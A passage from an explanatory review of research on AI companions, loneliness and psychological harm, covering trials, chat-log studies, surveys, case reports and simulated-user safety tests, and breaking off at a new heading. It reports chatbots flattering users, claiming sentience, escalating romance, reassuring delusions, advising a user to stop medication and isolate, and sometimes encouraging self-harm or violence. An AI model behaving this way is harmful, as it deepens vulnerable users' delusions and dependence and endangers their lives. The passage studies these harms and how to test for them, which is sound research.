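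The 2024 abstract says that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the later version in the Journal of Consumer Research, more cautiously reports "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The researchers, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, limit their claim to "the time scales of a day and a week".

The published version adds tests of self-disclosure and distraction, and reports that neither alone explains the benefit. According to Sasin, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did, and lonelier people benefited most. Journaling also involves putting feelings into words, so the user's own activity probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

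### Two weeks of messages or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether the benefit builds up (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either messaged a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. They completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

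In a trial described in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% in both the group that texted a chatbot and the group that kept a journal. Students in the two texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day. The chatbot group therefore received far more content than the journal group, and got replies to what they wrote, but ended up no less lonely than the journal group. With only about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot.

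The chatbot did improve students' mood more than journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But students expressed more empathy towards a human partner than towards the chatbot. Li suspects that the chatbot lacked this element because its users "never have the chance to give something back". Her explanation fits the one-sided care in a parasocial relationship, but the trial did not test it by varying how much students could give.

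Simpler explanations are also possible. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting. A third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A student who has made a new acquaintance on campus might report less loneliness for that reason, whatever the messages were like. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound.

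In a smaller study in Singapore, 52 students chatted with ChatGPT as a friend on five evenings and wrote in a journal on five others, for at least five minutes each time. Half chatted first and half journaled first, so the order should not have favoured either activity. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) reports that the students' self-esteem was higher after the week of journaling.

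Nobody measured self-esteem at the start, however, so journaling may have raised it, ChatGPT may have lowered it, or both. Self-esteem was also one of ten exploratory measures of well-being. If the groups did not truly differ on any of the ten and the measures were unrelated, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual threshold would be about 40%. The finding is worth testing again, but it isn't evidence that chatbots damage self-esteem.

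### Three and four weeks of assigned chatting

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games, which are also interactive. Overall, chatting with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

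Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more. The researchers did not assign people to see it that way, so this is a correlation, and both answers came from the same people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion in the four weeks after the study, so a medium can evidently bring people back without responding like a friend.

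*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a topic condition (personal, non-personal or a free choice).

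The table shows the differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for people's starting scores. A minus sign means less loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the dependence scale from 1 to 5.

| | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Researchers, at random |
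| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 | Researchers, at random |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Researchers, at random |
| More time each day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 | Participants |

The finding in the last row attracted the most concern. People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Fang said in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that the direction of cause and effect is still unsettled.

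The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups, but Fang and colleagues weakened these comparisons by adjusting for daily time, which itself depended on the assigned format. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so comparing the groups at equal minutes compares unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, the adjustment makes text look worse than it is. Comparing everyone assigned to each format, regardless of time, would avoid this problem.

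Across all nine groups, loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly over the month. The researchers acknowledge that, because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the season or the holidays. Participants also used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, or about two and a half hours over the month, which some users of companion apps might exceed in an evening.

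By contrast, PsyPost describes a longer study in which Replika users were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. The control group had access to counselling and attended events about mental health, so extra attention to the Replika users does not obviously explain the difference. The groups had similar loneliness scores at the start, but they may have differed in other ways if the researchers did not assign people at random.

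### Giving up AI for two weeks

All these trials had people use a chatbot for a few minutes a day. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, either for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. The study ran in the spring and summer of 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

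Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more among those who abstained for two weeks (p = 0.03). They also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 (p = 0.02).

Few participants had been using AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant had been replacing small exchanges with other people. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. In written comments, 42% of those who abstained mentioned better social interactions, and about as many noticed little or no change.

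This is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use makes people slightly lonelier, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew what they were giving up, and someone who has agreed to two weeks without AI may make a point of seeing friends. By the final survey, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the abstaining group, which had an $80 bonus at stake. If those who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, abstaining would look better than it was.

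The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 does not establish that the benefit grew. The first figure is an average over the two weeks, the second comes from a single survey that only 442 people answered, and their margins of error overlap widely. It is also unclear why the difference lasted. Participants who had abstained said they were still using AI less, but usage records, which only some participants shared, showed no significant difference between the groups. Those who abstained may have formed a habit of asking other people for help that outlasted the break.

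Experiments on leaving social media have found effects of a similar size. In one by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections spent more time with family and friends and reported slightly higher well-being. In two much larger experiments before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04.

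Giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state, but the experiment was too small to show that AI is less harmful to mood than social media. Its estimate for loneliness has a margin of error of about 0.09. If its estimate for mood was similarly precise, the experiment would probably have missed a change as small as those in the Facebook and Instagram experiments.

None of these experiments isolates interactivity. People who leave Facebook lose their friends' posts, the comments and the adaptive feed all at once. People who gave up ChatGPT lost a tool as well as a conversation partner. A static encyclopedia that answered their questions equally well might also have replaced a call to their mother.

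### Relief within the hour and no change within the month

The short and long trials measure different things. Within minutes of a chat, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how left out they felt. Li and Dunn's team gave students a questionnaire about companionship and being left out, but did so the day after the trial ended. A person can truthfully say that she feels less left out just after a friendly chat and, the next morning, that she is not close to anyone.

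Relief can also fade before the next chat. Suppose each daily chat lowers loneliness by r points and a share q of that relief is left 24 hours later. After many days, the relief still present just before the next chat is

r × q / (1 − q)

If each daily chat lowers loneliness by 6 points and the relief halves every four hours, 1/64 of it remains a day later, and the total carry-over from earlier chats is about a tenth of a point. If the relief halved only once a day, the carry-over would build up to 6 points. In the week-long experiment, people arrived for their chats about as lonely as the control group, which suggests that the relief fades within hours. A companion could then relieve loneliness every evening for a year without making its user less lonely in general.

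A gradual harm could also cancel a gradual benefit. If a woman who can't sleep uses a chatbot at four in the morning, it doesn't replace a conversation with her sister, who is asleep. If she also uses it at seven in the evening, it might replace a phone call. One missed call matters little, but after six months of them the sisters may have less to say to each other. A two-week trial would measure the comfort but miss most of this loss. If some users chat mainly when nobody else is available and others chat instead of seeing people, the average effect could be close to zero even though the first group benefits and the second is harmed.

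Even the deactivation experiment, which did detect a difference, may have been too short to show its full size. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising kept widening over the two weeks. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer also benefited more from giving it up, whereas their daily minutes of use made no difference. This could mean the effect develops over months of use, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

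How long a trial needs to last depends on the question. A week is enough to learn whether relief from loneliness lasts until the next day, provided researchers ask people how lonely they feel at random times as well as after chats. A week is too short to study the bond with a chatbot, because research cited by Guingrich and Graziano suggests that the bond takes about a week of regular contact to form. A trial should probably last at least three months, and preferably six, to show whether a companion replaces friends or helps people make them. It should also follow people for several weeks after they lose access, because the deactivation experiment found differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy only at its follow-up.

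Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 565 if people's loneliness at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8. Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people in total, so their null result doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one that appeared when people gave up AI.

Keeping people in a companion study may be harder than recruiting them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of Character.AI users in which only 37% took part again about a year later. The people who drop out could well be the ones whose lives have changed most.

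## Chat logs, surveys and case reports from everyday use

In trials of companion chatbots, researchers mostly asked people to chat for a few minutes a day. The conversations that worry families and regulators can last for hours, and researchers could not ethically assign them, so the evidence comes from people who chose to have them. Researchers can count signs of distress across millions of conversations in company logs, compare users through surveys, and learn what happened to one person from a case report. None of these sources is enough by itself to show what the chatbot caused, because people were not randomly assigned to chat.

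### Heavy users in ChatGPT's logs

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. Each classifier was a language model that answered one question about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. The researchers checked each classifier only on a small set of internal examples.

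The closest analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, each of whom had been among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a particular day. Even in this group, most people triggered most of the classifiers for emotional signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

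That is a tenth of the heaviest voice users, so the share of all ChatGPT users is probably much smaller. In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats.

Over three months, the emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased in a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases. If a man loses his job and starts talking to ChatGPT every night, the log will look like growing dependence, but it won't show whether he has also stopped seeing his friends.

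### How companies count distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment. Anthropic has estimated how many conversations with its model Claude are emotional. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's estimate in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, their study of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm.

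| Sign | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Emotional support, advice or companionship (Anthropic) | Conversations with Claude | 2.9% |
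| Delusional thinking (Moore and colleagues) | Messages from users who reported harm | 15.5% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The total over a year could be much larger if different people appear each week.

Signs this rare are hard to count accurately. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from its mistakes alone, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania. Moore and colleagues checked for this kind of error by reading every message their classifier marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. Classifiers also miss people who describe their distress indirectly.

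Even an accurate count would not show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. Many people are suicidal or psychotic for other reasons, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot they already use. To estimate how much the chatbot contributed, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use one become suicidal or psychotic.

### Inside the logs of delusional spirals

The 19 chat logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers recruited people through a support group, public announcements and word of mouth, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They used a language model to label messages with 28 codes, such as one for the chatbot claiming to be sentient. The model's labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers.

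Chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became about seven times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is what one would expect if the replies depended on the user's feelings, whereas the declarations of love in a romance novel are the same whatever the reader feels.

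Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up romance. The logs are not enough to separate these explanations.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third, although one passage of the paper gives the latter figure as 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

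The main thing missing is a comparison group. Moore and colleagues say their codes are not meant to be unique to delusional conversations. People who chat just as much and come to no harm may receive similar flattery. If they do, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people were harmed. Applying the same codes to the logs of equally heavy users who report no harm would help settle this.

### Surveys of companion users

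Surveys can cover users' lives outside the conversation, but a one-time survey provides little evidence about cause. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes one such survey of students who used Replika. It found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderately supported by the chatbot. These results are consistent with the chatbot either comforting lonely people or keeping them lonely.

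Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Estimates of how many people have an AI companion therefore depend heavily on whether people are asked for their main reason for using a chatbot or how they would describe it.

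People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall, while those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. The gap was wider among people who said they confided more in the chatbot. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, confiding in other people tends to have the opposite effect. Zhang and Zhao suspect confiding in chatbots does less good because chatbots cannot confide in return and may respond badly to serious distress.

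The finding about confiding is fragile. It was clear only when the researchers defined companionship users as the about 133 people who named companionship as their main purpose. When they used people's own descriptions of the relationship instead, the estimate shrank from −0.38 to −0.11 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Another, simpler explanation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that people in trouble have more to confide. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People having those conversations would probably report lower well-being than people discussing philosophy.

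A single well-being score can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on research that linked Replika to better personal well-being and worse offline relationships. Zhang's team averaged six questions covering both life satisfaction and social support into one score.

### Why a year of data does not settle the direction

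Following people over time should help separate cause from effect, because a cause comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, their emotional isolation, measured by a single question, later increased. Feeling less socially connected, measured by a broader questionnaire, predicted a later increase in chatbot use.

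*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) presents the two results together. They suggest a vicious circle, but they come from different measures. On the broader questionnaire, chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Scores on that questionnaire are more stable, so there may have been too little change for chatbot use to predict. Alternatively, the single question may have picked up passing moods. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

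Even a consistent result could have other causes. Suppose the woman who wakes at four starts sleeping worse in March. By June she is using the chatbot more at night, and by December she is too tired to see friends and feels lonely. Her chatbot use in June would predict her loneliness in December even if insomnia had caused both. Comparing her with her earlier self rules out her temperament, but not her insomnia, because her insomnia changed during the study.

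In the survey of Character.AI users that lost most of its participants, use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51 for intensity of use). *Living with AI Companions* reports that people who engaged more with chatbots at the start went on engaging more, and that those who engaged more a year later had lower well-being. The paper interprets this as a pathway from sustained use to lower well-being. But the later use and well-being were both measured at the one-year follow-up, so, as in a one-off study, the association between them can't show whether use lowered well-being.

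The paper also suggests that chatbots displace human company, because heavier users spent less time with people in person. The researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. The findings are also less certain because heavy users and people who had been doing well at the start were less likely to return for the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but not for anything that happened to people afterwards.

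Statistical adjustment can also hide an effect. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness, whereas neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. If heavy use leads to problematic use, which then makes people lonely, including problematic use in the same model can hide the effect of heavy use. The adjustment would not hide a real effect if lonely people are instead more likely to develop problematic use.

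*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. Both effects plausibly exist, but pooling studies makes an estimate more precise without removing a bias the studies share. The experiment that paid people to give up AI is better evidence that use can cause loneliness, though few of its participants had been using AI for company.

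### Attachment and addiction

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a review that lists "addiction-like attachment" and self-harm among the possible outcomes of emotional relationships with chatbots. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues used stricter definitions in their review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

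Dolan lists four signs of attachment in the psychological sense: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when distressed, drawing enough security from them to explore the world, and becoming distressed when separated from them. Problematic use involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. A man who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening might meet only one of these criteria, wanting to stay close.

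Part of the problem is how researchers measure dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* found that five of eight studies on emotional dependence used addiction frameworks even though they were examining attachment. The scoping review of mental health harms adds that questionnaires on AI dependence may not distinguish emotional from practical reliance, so a programmer who can't work without a chatbot could score much like a widower who can't sleep without talking to one.

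The review of 12 studies does not rule out addiction. It was not exhaustive, and the records of its original search were lost, so the researchers had to verify their sources afterwards. Studies that never measured loss of control or distress at separation can't show that these are absent. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots found growing sadness at the end of conversations, which is at least related to separation distress.

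Some users consider themselves addicted to chatbots. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one of them called r/ChatbotAddiction. Posts about addiction, relapse and recovery were common there. They help identify the problems users have, but because a forum with that name is likely to attract people who feel addicted, they can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

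### Torres, Brooks and the lawsuits

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it in May 2025 about the theory that reality is a simulation. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that he soon believed he was trapped in a false universe. The chatbot told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, and to see less of other people.

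That same month, Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He came to believe that the theory could break the encryption used across the internet. Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the transcript for the New York Times and found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini chatbot, which told him it was very unlikely to be true.

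The transcript shows that Brooks kept expressing doubts and that the replies overcame them. Without it, he might sound like a man who believed whatever he was told. A transcript can also show who first raised an idea, which the user or a relative may not remember accurately. Researchers can also stop a transcript at a chosen point and have a newer model write the next reply. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this with conversations from 18 users and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals.

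A transcript doesn't record how much the person was sleeping, what drugs they were taking or what their family said to them. It also doesn't show what would have happened if they had asked a search engine the same question.

The Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people harmed by AI, says it had collected almost 300 cases by early 2026. Moore and colleagues studied some logs that it supplied. They also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed. Doctors rarely ask every patient about chatbots, so such notes probably miss many cases.

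Several families have sued AI companies. They include the parents of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. Both boys had died by suicide. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms including dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

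A lawsuit is an allegation, and a settlement leaves the cause undecided. If a case reaches trial, the court has to decide whether a product contributed to one person's death. The court could find that it did even if such deaths are extremely rare, so a verdict would not show how dangerous chatbots are on average.

### Cases without a denominator

Dividing the Human Line Project's 300 cases by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users gives a rate of about one in 2.7 million. This is a very poor estimate of how often users are harmed, because most people who are harmed have probably never heard of the project, and some of its cases may involve other chatbots.

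Coincidence could also explain some of the reported cases. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of 800 million people would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would have been using it at the time, and some of their delusions would involve it. In 1919, psychiatrists were already describing patients who believed a machine was influencing them.

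Earlier alarms about media also relied on individual cases. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books led children into crime, and supported this with stories from his clinics. But most American children read comics then, so most young offenders would have read them even if comics were harmless. In 2012, Carol Tilley compared the book with Wertham's notes and found that he had altered and combined cases. A complete chat transcript makes such distortion easier to detect.

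Other alarms had some basis. For two centuries, people told stories about readers who had killed themselves in imitation of the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips compared suicide figures before and after front-page newspaper reports of suicides and found that deaths rose afterwards. These population figures established a danger that the anecdotes had only suggested.

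Interactivity weakens a common argument against such cases. Millions of children read the same comics as Wertham's patients and did not become criminals, which suggests that the comics alone were not enough to cause crime. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT without becoming deluded, but they didn't read what Torres read. His case should be compared with those of people who had similarly long and agreeable conversations, and only the companies have the logs needed to count them.

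### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was too sycophantic.

OpenAI said in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is an example, from a real product, of the slow feedback loop through training.

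The update can't fully explain the delusional spirals, since Torres and Brooks had their conversations in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. It still created something close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI made the change and people who were already struggling did not select themselves into it. Comparing signs of distress in the logs from just before, during and after those few days would avoid much of the selection that affects surveys, but it would miss any harm that takes weeks to develop.

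OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of the sycophantic model. The model did well in automated evaluations, and most users in a small live test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

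## How to test an interactive system for psychological harm

A conversation can do harm even when no single reply in it looks wrong, so adding a test for sycophancy would not have closed every gap in OpenAI's checks.

### Five acceptable replies

Suppose the woman who wakes at four tells a chatbot that she forgot a neighbour's name, and it replies that such lapses are common after a bad night. She says she also mislaid her keys, and it explains why that is rarely a sign of dementia. She asks for ten words to test herself with every morning, and it writes a list. She says she is afraid of losing track of the conversation at dinner with friends, and it says there is nothing wrong with staying at home when she is exhausted. Finally, she says it never gets impatient with her, and it thanks her and tells her to come back whenever she likes.

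A single-turn test, which scores one AI reply to one prompt, would probably pass all five replies. But by the end of the conversation, she has a daily checking ritual, a reason to avoid her friends and a habit of going to the chatbot for comfort, and the chatbot has never suggested seeing a doctor about her sleep. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this kind of pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which the chatbot keeps giving replies that would help most people but reinforce whatever maintains this user's problem.

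The table compares four ways of looking for such harms.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn test | A bad reply to a known prompt | Harm that builds up over several replies | Very little computing |
| Conversation with a simulated user | Replies that get worse as a user persists | Any effect on a real person | More computing, and clinicians to write profiles and check scores |
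| Experiment with people | Changes in what people believe, feel and do | Rare harms, slow harms and harms too severe to risk causing | Payments to thousands of people, and weeks or months of work |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms among millions of users | Whatever people don't type, and what would have happened without the chatbot | Users' privacy, and any harm done before someone notices |

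### Conversations with simulated users

Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, a system in which an AI model plays a user with a mental health problem. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, seeking reassurance or becoming close to the chatbot. Each of the 30 simulated users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including reinforcement of false beliefs, encouragement of dependence and poor responses to self-harm.

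The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations deteriorated almost at once and others gradually, while a few recovered. Simulated users without a mental health problem got safer replies, even when they had the same aims. Because the simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, these results show what a persistent user can draw out of a chatbot rather than how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

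The researchers also tested whether one message could change the course of a conversation. They replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and a modest difference remained over the next five exchanges. A feedback loop would be expected to produce this result, but the chatbot may simply have been matching the tone of its own last message.

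To check the automated judge's scores, 27 clinicians made 488 ratings of individual exchanges. The judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians who rated the same exchange. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians evidently disagree a good deal about which replies are concerning. They found most of the exchanges plausible and rated only 1% as clearly artificial. Microsoft paid for these ratings and employs one of the lead researchers, and it makes a rival chatbot that the study did not include.

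A newer test better isolates the effect of the user's behaviour. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers, and an AI model acted them out with 18 chatbots. At a chosen point, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the teenager's reply explains any systematic difference in what followed.

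A single-turn test ends before the user can reply, so it can't detect failures that occur in response to the user's replies. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal instead of accepting it, the chatbots' failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for offering a mental health diagnosis and by 11.9 points for helping with substance misuse. When the teenager turned down outside help, the failure rate for emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points.

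Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and giving them instructions on how to keep teenagers safe cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases that included such signs. A chatbot failed a scenario if it failed in any version of it, so these rates are higher than the share of individual conversations that went wrong.

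### Scenarios built from real cases

Clinicians can only write scenarios they think of. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to serious harm, including some that led to the lawsuits described earlier. There were three cases each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 expanded these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. It then wrote each user's messages, which became more alarming in stages based on clinical models of how each condition develops.

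Four AI models answered these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither. Excluding neutral replies, it judged that 48% made harm more likely at the first stage, compared with 35% at the fourth. The models were better at recognising an obvious crisis than the early signs of one, when a good reply might do the most to prevent it.

This method has a serious weakness as a test of interaction. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the user deteriorated whatever the chatbot said, even if a reply would have calmed a real person. The method therefore tests only half of the feedback loop, the chatbot's responses to the user.

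The judge was also given only the scenario description and one exchange at a time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld the earlier messages to keep them from influencing its verdict on the latest reply. This is a reasonable way to score replies independently, but such a judge could easily miss a pattern like the one in the sleepless woman's conversation.

### When AI models play both user and judge

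Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested four models, and GPT-5 scored highest, with 86.7% of its replies judged helpful, compared with 25.8% for a model popular for role-play. GPT-5 may well have been the safest of the four, but it had also written the scenarios and the users' messages, and a smaller model from the same family had judged the replies. The study can't rule out that the judge favoured replies that resembled its own.

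SIM-VAIL has a similar problem. Claude models played the users and the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the safest score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. When the researchers retested Claude with GPT-5 as both user and judge, its score rose to 1.9. They conclude that favouritism does not explain Claude's lead, but they compared its new score with its rivals' original scores from Claude models, and GPT-5 might have scored the rivals differently too. The choice of judge probably mattered less than the choice of simulated user, because a GPT model that rescored the original conversations agreed closely with the Claude judge (r = 0.91).

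Two judges can agree and still both miss the same problem. Of the five vulnerabilities in SIM-VAIL, obsessive-compulsive disorder got the least concerning scores, and of the six user aims, seeking reassurance did. Yet reassurance is the problem in the sleepless woman's conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which counts false certainty as a violation, reassurance made up 56.5% of all violations when the user followed a fixed script and 48.5% when the user adapted to the chatbot. The chatbots in SIM-VAIL may have handled reassurance better, or its judge may have wrongly scored harmful reassurance as kindness.

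It is also unclear what a realistic simulated user would look like. Clinicians can judge whether a conversation seems plausible, but therapy transcripts are a poor standard for comparison. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk, notes that people are usually much more direct with chatbots than in therapy. Simulated users can also reproduce stereotypes about the people they represent. Mock and colleagues had clinicians rate their simulated teenagers, but no actual teenagers checked them.

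Tests with simulated users measure whether a chatbot behaves in ways that experts consider risky. Their main limitation is that they cannot show how that behaviour affects people, such as whether it leads them to lose sleep or stop seeing friends. Better simulations would not remove this limitation, because only a study of people can measure those effects.

### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

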